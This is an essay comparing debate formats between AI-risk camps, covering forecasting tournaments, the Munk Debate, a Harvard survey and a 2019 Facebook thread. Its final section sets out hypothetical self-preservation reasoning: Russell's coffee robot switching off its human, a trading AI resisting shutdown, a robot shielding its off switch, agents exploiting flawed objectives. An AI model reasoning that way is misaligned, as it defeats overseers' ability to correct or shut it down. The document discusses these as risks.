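# Which Formats of Debate Between AI Risk Camps Produce Argumentative Progress

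## The camps, the five formats and how progress can be measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers, forecasters and writers disagree widely about how likely that is. They have argued about it on stage, in social media threads, in published essays, in long recorded dialogues and in joint forecasting exercises, and they still disagree. Whether some formats work better than others depends on what counts as progress, and agreement alone is a poor sign of it.

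### The two camps and the claim they dispute

People in the concerned camp put a substantial probability on AI causing an existential catastrophe this century, while skeptics put it very low or think the question badly posed. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought eleven members of each camp together for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median concerned participant initially put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median skeptic at 0.1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions.

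The disputed claim defined a catastrophe as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years, starting before 2100, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. This excludes some outcomes that worry people, such as AI systems taking control but keeping humans alive. One concerned participant lowered their probability of catastrophe from 65% to 55%, partly because they gave such outcomes more weight.

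Views vary within each camp. By the end of the project, the skeptics' forecasts ran from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%, so the highest skeptic forecast was close to the lowest concerned one. Measured as a ratio, the skeptics differed from one another far more than the median skeptic differed from the median concerned participant. Several skeptics disliked the label, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A reader replying to the forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* doubted that any one person could speak for all skeptics, and gave the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as examples of skeptics with different doubts.

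The camps agree on more than their headline numbers suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. The camps also don't seem to differ much in their values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what optimists and pessimists said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, traces the dispute mainly to differences in causal models, forecasts and ideas about intelligence and control, and interprets the 2023 project the same way. If that is right, evidence could in principle settle a good part of the dispute.

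### The five formats

Five features of a format could plausibly affect how an argument goes. The table gives the usual case, and individual events depart from it.

| Format | Audience | Time to reply | Speech or writing | Moderator | Numbers required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage event | In the room, sometimes voting | Seconds | Speech | Yes | Rarely from speakers, sometimes from the audience |
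| Social media thread | Anyone, and anyone can join in | Minutes to days | Writing | Rarely | No |
| Essay exchange or joint statement | Readers | Days to months | Writing | Sometimes an editor | No |
| Long dialogue | Listeners or readers, usually afterwards | Seconds if spoken, hours if written | Either | Often | Sometimes |
| Joint forecasting exercise | Mostly the other participants | Hours to weeks | Mostly writing, some calls | Yes | Yes |

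Stage events are short. Some have two teams and a vote before and after, as at the Munk Debate on AI in Toronto in 2023, and others have a single advocate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a single-advocate evening at Harvard. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. He and Kestin then talked for about 35 minutes, and Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues beforehand. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

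The 2023 forecasting project was at the other extreme. Skeptics worked on it for a median of 80 hours, and concerned participants for a median of 31. They argued mainly on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other camp, and the two had to summarize each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. Moderators joined most of these calls and stepped in a few times when forum threads turned combative. Everyone also had to give probabilities for 33 questions, spending about ten minutes per question, and for four more that took about an hour each.

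An audience changes what a speaker is trying to do. In *Double Crux*, a handbook chapter on resolving disagreements, Sabien observes that a person who argues to win gains by hiding the structure of their beliefs. They may hide the one reason that matters in a list of eleven and let the opponent waste effort on the rest. Time to reply matters because it lets people look things up. One reader of Sabien's chapter complained that pairs who practiced its method tried to find a testable claim by thinking alone, on subjects where they should have consulted a textbook.

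Sabien retells a story about the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, whose team in the 1950s had agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When Kent asked team members what probability they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Two debaters who agree that AI poses a "serious" risk may likewise have very different probabilities in mind.

### Cruxes, and how to put a date on a dispute

A person's crux is a claim that, if they changed their mind about it, would also change their mind about the main question. A double crux is a crux that both sides share, and the term also refers to the method of looking for one together. The method comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Suppose one person believes A and another denies it. They look for a claim B on which they also disagree, where the believer would give up A if B proved false and the denier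 would accept A if B proved true. In CFAR's example, A is "students should wear uniforms" and B might be "uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes".

The pair can stop there and still have gained something. Sabien counts it as success when both people accept the same if-then statements, because their argument has then become a question about the world that somebody could study. Often no single B exists. CFAR allows that a person may have eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to support the belief, and long arguments about AI risk may well have that structure.

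Sabien also admits that the technique has had no formal study. A reader suggested in a comment on the LessWrong posting of *Double crux* that the method may work mainly by giving people something to do other than win. If so, any format that changes the goal might work just as well.

Forecasters define a crux more loosely, as a matter of degree, because a single fact would rarely overturn someone's beliefs about the future. In the 2023 project, a crux was a question whose answer should change a person's forecast about catastrophe. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. The researchers weighted the size of each change by how likely it was, so an alarming event that almost nobody expected could rank low.

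To use a claim this way, people have to operationalize it, which means restating it as a question about whether an observable event will happen by a set date. The claim that AI will transform the economy is too vague, because one person may picture driverless taxis and another the end of paid work, and they can argue for years without realizing they mean different things. Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead whether, by 2070, world output in some year would exceed 115% of the highest level in any earlier full year. They chose World Bank data to settle the question, compared output with the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession would not count, and excluded output from AI systems outside human control.

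The camps clearly disagreed on this version of the question. Concerned participants' answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and skeptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. But a precise, dated question can expose a disagreement without helping to resolve it, and this one made a bad double crux because participants disagreed about what a yes would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. One concerned participant put the risk at 1% with such growth and 19.8% without it, reasoning that because the question included a clause about human control, the growth would show that people could manage powerful AI.

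### Five tests of progress

The comparison of formats rests on five tests.

1. Each side can restate the other's view to the other side's satisfaction. The person whose view it is has to be the judge. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the two groups' summaries themselves and found a good match, but they never asked participants directly whether the other group had understood them, and some participants volunteered that it had not.
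2. The participants state their cruxes precisely enough for a stranger to tell how each one came out.
3. The participants revise their views and say why. A revision can be a matter of scope. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents, few respondents had abandoned a theory, but some had learned when their own held and when the opponent's did.
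4. The exchange leaves something that other people can reuse, such as a forecasting question, a bet or a joint text.
5. Later events can show who was right. The main claim is no use for this. Nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast of extinction, and survival to 2100 would hardly refute a person who had said 20%. Nearer claims have to do the work, and it remains unclear how far success on questions about 2030 should count in favor of anyone's view of 2100.

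A format can do well on some of these measures and badly on others, partly because they capture benefits to different people. *Why They Disagree* distinguishes between helping observers understand a dispute and reconciling the people arguing. A debate that changes neither speaker's mind may still show a listener where the two disagree.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

The obvious measure of progress is convergence, a narrowing of the gap between the two sides' stated views. One problem is that the amount of convergence depends on the scale used. Over the 2023 project, the concerned median fell from 25% to 20% and the skeptical median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned median was still about 167 times the skeptical one, down from 250 times.

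A deeper trouble comes from the arithmetic of belief. Let U be the catastrophe and C some possible event that bears on it. Every future in which U happens either contains C or does not, so

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

where P(U|C) means the probability of U given that C happens. The right-hand side is the average of the two beliefs a person might hold after learning about C, weighted by how likely each is. A rational person's expected later belief therefore equals their present belief. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models come up with cruxes, starts from the same identity.

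In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her forecast to 28%. The rule then requires her forecast to fall to 15.7% if AI does not show this ability by 2030. She has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3, so her expected change is zero. Alice can expect to change her mind, but if she expects her forecast to rise or fall on average, her current probabilities are inconsistent.

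One skeptic in the project told a partner on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their own forecast, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized that the forecast must already be too low and raised it tenfold. Most participants kept to the arithmetic without such help. The researchers dropped only six of 647 sets of forecasts as logically impossible.

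The rule also limits how far each camp can expect to move. A skeptic at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because those cases alone would push the expected estimate above 0.1%. Someone at 25% could consistently see a three-in-four chance of falling to 1%, as long as their estimate rose to about 97% in the remaining cases. The concerned may therefore move more percentage points than the skeptics even if the skeptics are not stubborn.

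The rule also allows one person to expect another to move. If Bob thinks the copying ability is only 5% likely by 2030, he expects Alice to come down from 20% to about 16.3% on average, while Alice expects no net change. Both can be coherent, and they could bet on their disagreement. So a good exchange between reasonable people may produce no net convergence. Researchers can sensibly measure in advance how much an answer would move one person (its value of information) or change the gap between two people (its value of discrimination).

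A famous argument that reasonable people should end up agreeing rests on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. He proved that two people must hold the same beliefs if they start with identical prior probabilities, update them exactly as probability theory requires, and have common knowledge of each other's resulting beliefs and rationality. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the assumption of identical priors problematic and add that honest estimates are hard to turn into common knowledge.

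Debaters about AI risk break every one of these conditions. The skeptics in the 2023 project tended to start from the thought that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. A speaker trying to win has reason to overstate or understate their estimate. Debaters also have little trust in the other side's rationality. The median skeptic would not have changed their estimate on learning that most of a list of five well-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had halved theirs. The theorem also involves no exchange of reasons, so two ideal reasoners could reach agreement by trading estimates back and forth without a listener learning anything about AI.

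Real people sometimes do a version of this. One skeptic doubled a forecast "in light of most people being above me", citing the wisdom of crowds. That counts as convergence and may even be sensible, but the change wasn't caused by an argument.

People can also converge on an error. The usual reason for trusting a crowd is Condorcet's jury theorem. As Bostrom and colleagues summarize it, a group's average guess tends to approach the truth as the group grows, if each member is more likely than not to guess correctly and their errors are uncorrelated. After weeks of reading one another's reasoning, people's errors are no longer independent, and a group that has reached agreement through discussion may be more confident without being closer to the truth.

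### What gets in the way of comparing formats

Nobody has randomly assigned people to argue about AI risk in different formats, so differences in results between formats could also come from other factors, such as who agreed to take part. Before anyone spoke at the Harvard event, the median respondent put the risk between 40% and 60%, whereas AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants partly for being collaborative and paid them by the hour. If its forum was calmer than a typical social media thread, recruitment and pay could explain that as well as the format could. Skeptics may be especially hard to recruit. Another reply to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* predicted that the vast majority would not care enough to engage seriously.

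The topic and even the exact wording of the question also matter. When the 2023 project asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptical median was 1% and the concerned median was 32%, about a thirtyfold gap. The gap on existential catastrophe was well over a hundredfold, with the same people and the same format.

The year of a debate also matters, because people arguing about AI in 2019 and in 2026 had different facts to argue from, whatever the format. Kestin and Soares note, for example, that AI systems reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted.

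Another problem with long exchanges is that the world changes while they run. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had just come out when the 2023 project began, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them gave those responses as the reason. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Yet when the researchers had asked about particular policies as possible cruxes, concerned forecasters often expected them to make little difference. People may be poor judges of what will change their minds, which is a problem for any method that begins by asking them.

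## Audience votes before and after stage events

The best-known stage debate about AI risk took place on June 22, 2023, before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* records that Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Montreal AI institute Mila, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared a Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks, so the audience could not decide the question by deferring to the more eminent side.

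### A swing of three points

In the opening vote, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. When the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, asked whether they might change their minds depending on what they heard, 92% said yes. Each speaker then had six minutes to open and a shorter turn for rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then the closing statements.

The voting app failed during the second vote. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, Griffiths tried a show of hands, called the result a draw for now and promised to email ticket holders a ballot. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, admits to a heavy bias toward the motion. He counted the hands visible behind the stage and found almost a tie. He first saw a result of 61 to 39, but a reader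 of his post later reported the organizers' final tally of 64 to 36.

Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a 4% gain for opponents of the motion, while the organizers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), reports 3%. The published shares differ by three points, so three is the figure to use. Rounding probably explains the 4% figure. For example, an opening share of 67.4% and a closing share of 63.6% would round to 67% and 64%, although they differ by 3.8 points.

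In a notice six days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote totals don't establish this, because a swing is a net figure and people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. If the same people voted both times, the share who switched could have been anywhere from 3%, if they all moved the same way, to 69%, if 36% of the audience left the motion's side and 33% joined it. The true figure was probably nearer the low end, but the totals can't confirm that.

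### Why so small a swing produces a winner

The opponents won the debate even though almost two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. In this kind of contest, often called an Oxford-style debate, the side that gains more support between the two votes wins, regardless of who has the majority. The rule is sensibly meant to keep a team from winning just because the audience already agreed with it. But when the organizers count only votes for and against, even a tiny shift produces a winner.

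The American series Intelligence Squared asked its audience to vote for, against or undecided before and after each debate, and compared how much each side had gained. The results were often close. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) found that the two sides' gains differed by less than ten percentage points in 30% of the series' debates.

The rule also favors whichever side starts out less popular, because that side has more people to win over. In Toronto the opponents could gain up to 67 points and the supporters only 33. Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes the extreme case, in which a speaker whose position nobody accepts at the start cannot lose. Caplan also relays the economist Alex Tabarrok's complaint that implausibly many people call themselves undecided before such debates. Tabarrok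 doubted that 30% of an audience could have no view on whether paying for sex is wrong. If people who already lean toward one side call themselves undecided and later vote for that side, their votes look like persuasion.

The Munk result is also weak because nobody has published how many people returned the email ballot. If nobody changed their mind, but half of the motion's opponents returned the ballot and only 44% of its supporters did, the result would still have been 64 to 36. The whole swing could have come from supporters who didn't return the ballot because they thought their side had already won or found the evening irritating.

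Organizers can deal with this problem by counting only people who vote twice. *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* explains that the Soho Forum, a New York debate series, does this automatically. Epstein concedes that people can still game the vote. A partisan only has to vote for the other side at the start and for their own side at the end.

The motion gave no probability or date, so even a perfect count would not have shown what people took it to mean. In their closing statements, its supporters argued that even a small chance of disaster justified a yes vote. Someone who accepted that reading could have lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 5% and voted yes both times. Someone else could have kept an estimate of 5% throughout and switched from yes to no after deciding that 5% was too low to call a threat.

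### How the two sides talked past each other

A supporter of the motion who analyzed the debate a few days later found five ways the speakers had talked past each other. Several result from the wording of the motion, and the speakers' interviews and statements support most of the five.

One confusion was over whether to count people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. LeCun argued that engineers would make AI safe, as they had made jet engines safe. If that proved impossible, he told Griffiths in an interview published by The Hub, a Canadian news site, "we're just not going to build it". Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody would do the work. The analyst compared this to fire in a city. An outside observer may say that fires rarely spread, but the fire chief has to treat them as a serious danger because it is his department's work that stops them from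 spreading. Both can be right, because the observer means the risk with the fire department in place and the chief means the risk without it. LeCun and Bengio may have disagreed about both risks, but the motion didn't require them to separate the two.

The speakers also kept returning to how soon powerful AI would arrive and whether it would come from large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be five to 20 years away and took the recent progress of language models as evidence. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in a similar period, but through a different design. Mitchell expected neither in the foreseeable future. These disagreements don't settle whether AI research poses a threat at some point. The analyst remarked that astronomers who found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would readily call it an existential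 threat. This objection to focusing on timing also applied to the analyst's own side, since Bengio had come close to conceding on stage that the worry depended on short timelines. He had been clearer in his interview, saying he would worry even if such systems were 20 years off.

The debaters also argued about policy. Tegmark wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, as drug makers must, and LeCun wanted powerful AI to be open source. Mitchell warned against giving up the benefits of AI because of speculation. A person's view of the danger doesn't determine their view of these policies. For example, someone who thinks the danger is remote can still want companies to test their products.

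Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and disinformation. That may be a good reason to discuss something else if the risk is negligible, but it isn't evidence that the risk is negligible. If the chance of extinction within 50 years were 10%, roughly what the analyst believed, discussing it would be worth the distraction.

The last problem was tone. The analyst thought both sides made real arguments in ways that also signaled what kind of people belonged on each side. Bengio's side brought up fossil fuel companies that had hidden the damage they did, and Mitchell compared calls to halt AI research with unfounded fears about vaccines. Such comparisons have some logical content, but they also imply that agreeing with the other team would put listeners in bad company.

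The same analyst also guessed at the cruxes. With LeCun, the main one seemed to be technical: whether his proposed design, in which built-in objectives and safety constraints govern an AI system's behavior, would really produce obedient machines. With Mitchell, there seemed to be several: whether anyone can be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away, whether 30 years counts as the foreseeable future, whether a machine that understood what people value would also care about it, and whether a danger needs a mathematical model tested against data before people take it seriously. These questions are far more specific than the motion, but they are one opponent's guesses, made after the debate, about what LeCun and Mitchell would find decisive.

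### Cruxes and revisions on stage

In interviews recorded shortly before the debate, Griffiths came close to asking for cruxes when he asked all four speakers which argument on the other side they found most credible. Mitchell named the misuse of AI by malicious people, then explained why she didn't believe it would threaten humanity's existence. Tegmark and Bengio talked about reasons for hope, such as a growing willingness to take the danger seriously and the prospect of regulation, partly because Griffiths had suggested such answers in his question. Griffiths also asked LeCun what he would have to see to become concerned. LeCun didn't name anything, and instead explained why he disagreed with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had recently become alarmed.

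LeCun's answer about the other side's best argument was more useful. He called the language models of the day "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would remain so if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, which he did not expect. That is close to a crux, although he added that people would eventually abandon such systems. It was hardly a double crux, because Bengio also thought that language models lacked some ingredients of human thought and was worried because many researchers were working to supply them. Proof that scaling alone would fail would have supported LeCun's position without removing Bengio's reason for concern.

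LeCun also bet that language models that produce text one piece at a time would disappear within five years, by mid-2028. He expected their replacements to be easier to control and perhaps able to reason and plan. At the end of 2026 the leading AI systems were still language models, but they could reason and plan much better than those of 2023. If that continues, LeCun will have been right about some of the abilities but wrong about the technology. He did not say how to judge a mixed result.

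On stage, the speakers seem to have done less than this. In the machine-generated summary of the recording, nobody restates an opponent's view for approval, names a finding that would change their mind, or revises a position. The summary could have left out a brief concession, though it does include a small one, that the risk was not zero. Bengio said he had heard no convincing argument for not worrying and was open to one, but he didn't say what it would have to establish.

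By von Wendt's account, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Mitchell declined to give a figure. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. If LeCun accepted that figure, their estimates differed by a factor of at least ten million. That gap would have justified spending the rest of the evening on the reasons for it, but the discussion moved on to other subjects.

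Von Wendt originally reported that Bengio had put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. A commenter who was evidently Bengio corrected him, saying that the figures were for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. Von Wendt had misunderstood the claim even though he was sympathetic and knew the subject. The comment didn't mention any change in Bengio's own views.

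### The Harvard evening

The survey by Kestin and Soares avoided several of the Munk Debate's problems. At Harvard in March 2026, they asked the audience the same questions before and after the event and matched each person's answers. They offered seven ranges of probability, from under 5% to above 95%, whereas Munk voters could only answer yes or no. They also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which removes much of the ambiguity about whether to count preventive efforts.

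Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people's estimates stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and six moved down. These changes depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
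|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all about the arguments before.

Confidence also rose, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among those who had known only a little about the topic. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. It could equally be a sign of successful persuasion, since listeners who hear a convincing case for an unfamiliar view will often feel better informed whether or not the case is sound.

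Differences by familiarity raise some doubt about how much newcomers learned. Before the event, people's estimates didn't differ significantly with how much they knew. Afterward, less familiar people gave higher estimates than more familiar ones. If the talk had mainly passed on what well-informed people already knew, newcomers' estimates should have moved closer to theirs, but they moved further away. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments Kestin raised, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing is easier to align with human goals. The experts may also have heard the whole case before and had nothing new to respond to. The evidence for both explanations is weak because there were only ten experts, two of whom changed their estimates.

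The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 93% of the matched respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll. Soares was the only advocate on stage, and he and his interviewer wrote the paper. Kestin and Soares warn that people may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after listening to him, even anonymously. The survey is good evidence that an hour with a capable advocate can change the views of interested newcomers. It doesn't show how the audience would have responded if Soares had debated LeCun instead of being interviewed.

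### What winning teams do

Larger studies have covered stage debates on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues analyzed 108 Intelligence Squared debates held between 2006 and 2015, on topics from foreign policy to organic food. Each team of two or three experts gave opening statements, answered questions and challenges for about half an hour, and gave closing statements. The researchers identified the words each team used unusually often in its opening and tracked how much both teams used them in the discussion. They also looked for words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other then used at least twice.

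Winning teams took up more of the points their opponents introduced. They also seemed to drop their own prepared points more sharply once the discussion began, though that difference may be due to chance. In a debate about whether millennials "stand a chance", the losing side praised young people for volunteering more than earlier generations did, and the winning side replied that students volunteered to get into college. A computer model that used only such patterns picked the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

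This is mildly encouraging, because teams that listen do better than teams that recite a script. But teams mostly took up their opponents' points to attack them. Annotators checked a sample of 50 points that teams had taken up and discarded 13 because the speakers were using the same word for different ideas. Of the remaining 37, teams challenged 26 and supported seven, and four were unclear. A team that attacks a point may understand it well without being close to conceding it.

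In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) studied 118 debates from the same series. A model that used only features of language picked the winner 66% of the time, rising to 74% when it also estimated how strong each topic was for each side. Three people who didn't know the results judged 44% of the winners' topics strong, compared with 30% of the losers'. So content matters as well as style, at least before an educated audience with a firm moderator.

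In that study, however, "strong" means persuasive, and the judges often disagreed about which topics qualified. Wang and colleagues also found that about 61% of winners' topic shifts were to topics that favored their own side, compared with 54% of losers' shifts. Winners often left a topic on which both sides had good arguments for one on which only they did. This is a sound tactic, but it moves the discussion away from the topics where a crux is most likely to be. It gives some support to Sabien's worry that people who argue to win will hide the structure of their beliefs.

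### Reach, accountability and rhetoric

The best argument for stage debates is that they reach people who are new to the subject. They fill halls, attract press coverage and leave recordings that anyone can watch. Specialists also still use the format. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* give conflicting accounts of where AI is heading, and their authors have debated live. But reaching people may not change their minds. *Vote Choice Formation and Minimal Effects of TV Debates* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) found that televised debates had little effect on voters across 62 elections, although people choosing a party usually have firmer loyalties than people hearing about AI risk for the first time.

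Stage debates also make people defend their claims in public. After the Munk Debate, anyone could cite LeCun's comparison with asteroids or Mitchell's refusal to give a number. LeCun and Mitchell, who both opposed the motion, disagreed with each other about whether human-level AI was on its way, which listeners might not have learned from reading either of them alone. A vote would not have recorded two other reactions to the debate. Von Wendt came away with a higher opinion of LeCun, who had acknowledged that advanced AI would be enormously powerful and that there were things its developers must not do. One of von Wendt's readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments but moved slightly toward Bengio, because LeCun and Mitchell had offered nothing the reader didn't already know and accept.

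Critics reply that competition teaches people the wrong lessons. Six days after the Munk Debate, another group held an "undebate" on AI in Toronto. *Our First Public Undebate*, the announcement in Now Playing Toronto, argued that debates often worsen polarization and make people care more about their side winning than about learning. The psychologist Steven Pinker has turned down a stage debate on AI risk. Von Wendt's advice to his side illustrates the problem. He suspected that Mitchell's outright dismissal of the danger had made LeCun look moderate, and proposed pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, to get the same effect. That might well win votes, but it would do so by making Bengio look more reasonable without changing his arguments.

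The criticism that stage debates reward rhetoric is therefore partly right. Audiences respond to substance, but speakers score nothing for conceding a point, stating a precise probability or explaining what would prove them wrong, and doing any of these could lose them votes.

### The audience's minds and the debaters' minds

A swing in the audience vote is almost no evidence of whether the speakers changed their minds. Organizers choose speakers because they hold firm and opposite views, and don't usually poll them afterward. The 92% in Toronto who said they might change their minds were audience members. A speaker who changed sides on stage would let down their partner and give the other team the win.

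Speakers also have less to learn from the event than the audience does. LeCun had known Bengio and Hinton for decades and had heard their worries directly, so very little of what Tegmark said can have been new to him, though most of it was new to some of the audience. The Harvard figures fit this explanation, since people who already knew more changed their views less.

Bengio had changed his mind about the danger of superhuman AI a few months before he went on stage. He told Griffiths that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to think the question through. LeCun said Hinton had also changed his view after seeing what new AI systems could do, concluding that human-level AI might be about 20 years away rather than the 50 or 100 he had long assumed.

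## What social media threads between the camps record

A social media thread usually has no moderator, time limit or closing vote, so its quality depends on what people choose to write. The best-preserved thread between the camps ran on Facebook in the autumn of 2019, after LeCun shared a Scientific American article he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. According to the article, evolution gave animals a survival instinct that can lead to this drive, but AI never had to evolve. Pace (2019) preserved the discussion by copying it to the forum LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

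### The coffee robot

A commenter named Elliot Olds replied that the people most worried about AI don't base their argument on any such instinct. They expect a capable system to seek power and protect itself because both are useful for almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would stop it from making money. Olds had never seen LeCun address this point directly.

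Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then offered a toy example using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell observed that the best plan always includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the agent hatred or a survival instinct.

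Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and p is the chance that the human switches the agent off. If the agent leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, it gets 1, as long as pressing doesn't itself reduce its reward. Pressing is then better whenever p is above zero.

Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers:

1. The robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then.
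2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.
3. Designers would keep a way to add new terms to the goal when the machine misbehaved, much as education and laws shape people.
4. Even a brilliant machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

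Zador disputed the claim that a robot's best plan was to switch off the human. He argued that killing people is risky because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, and that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could put a force field around its off switch instead. He added that killing other creatures is not a common solution in nature. Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

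The same arithmetic covers both objections. If pressing the button carries a risk r that the robot fails to deliver the coffee, as Zador argued, the robot gains from pressing it only when r is smaller than p. If the designers subtract a penalty c for harming people, as LeCun proposed, the robot gains only when c is smaller than p. So Russell was right about his model, and LeCun and Zador were right that nobody has to build a robot that matches it. But a penalty for harming people does not discourage the force field, which leaves open whether designers can think of everything they need to penalize.

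### Where the arguments stopped

LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, likewise asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share human values. Russell replied that people do so all the time, for instance by building systems that choose social media posts to get the most clicks. Another commenter, Richard Mallah, added that there are too many caveats to write into a goal one by one, and that companies have commercial reasons to release AI before it is safe enough.

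LeCun then pointed out that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He meant this as an example of people correcting a bad objective, while Russell took it as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, but the larger dispute depends on whether people would have time to correct a much more powerful system. Bengio raised this in the last comment of the transcript. He wrote that more capable agents exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to react.

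LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed and which many people regard as an existential threat or close to one. LeCun didn't respond to the example. Replying to a different comment, he said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. He had earlier said that without some visible path to such a system, they were "arguing about the sex of angels." Russell thought this a weak argument because one doesn't need to know how a future system will pursue a fixed objective to see that pursuing it more effectively could be a problem.

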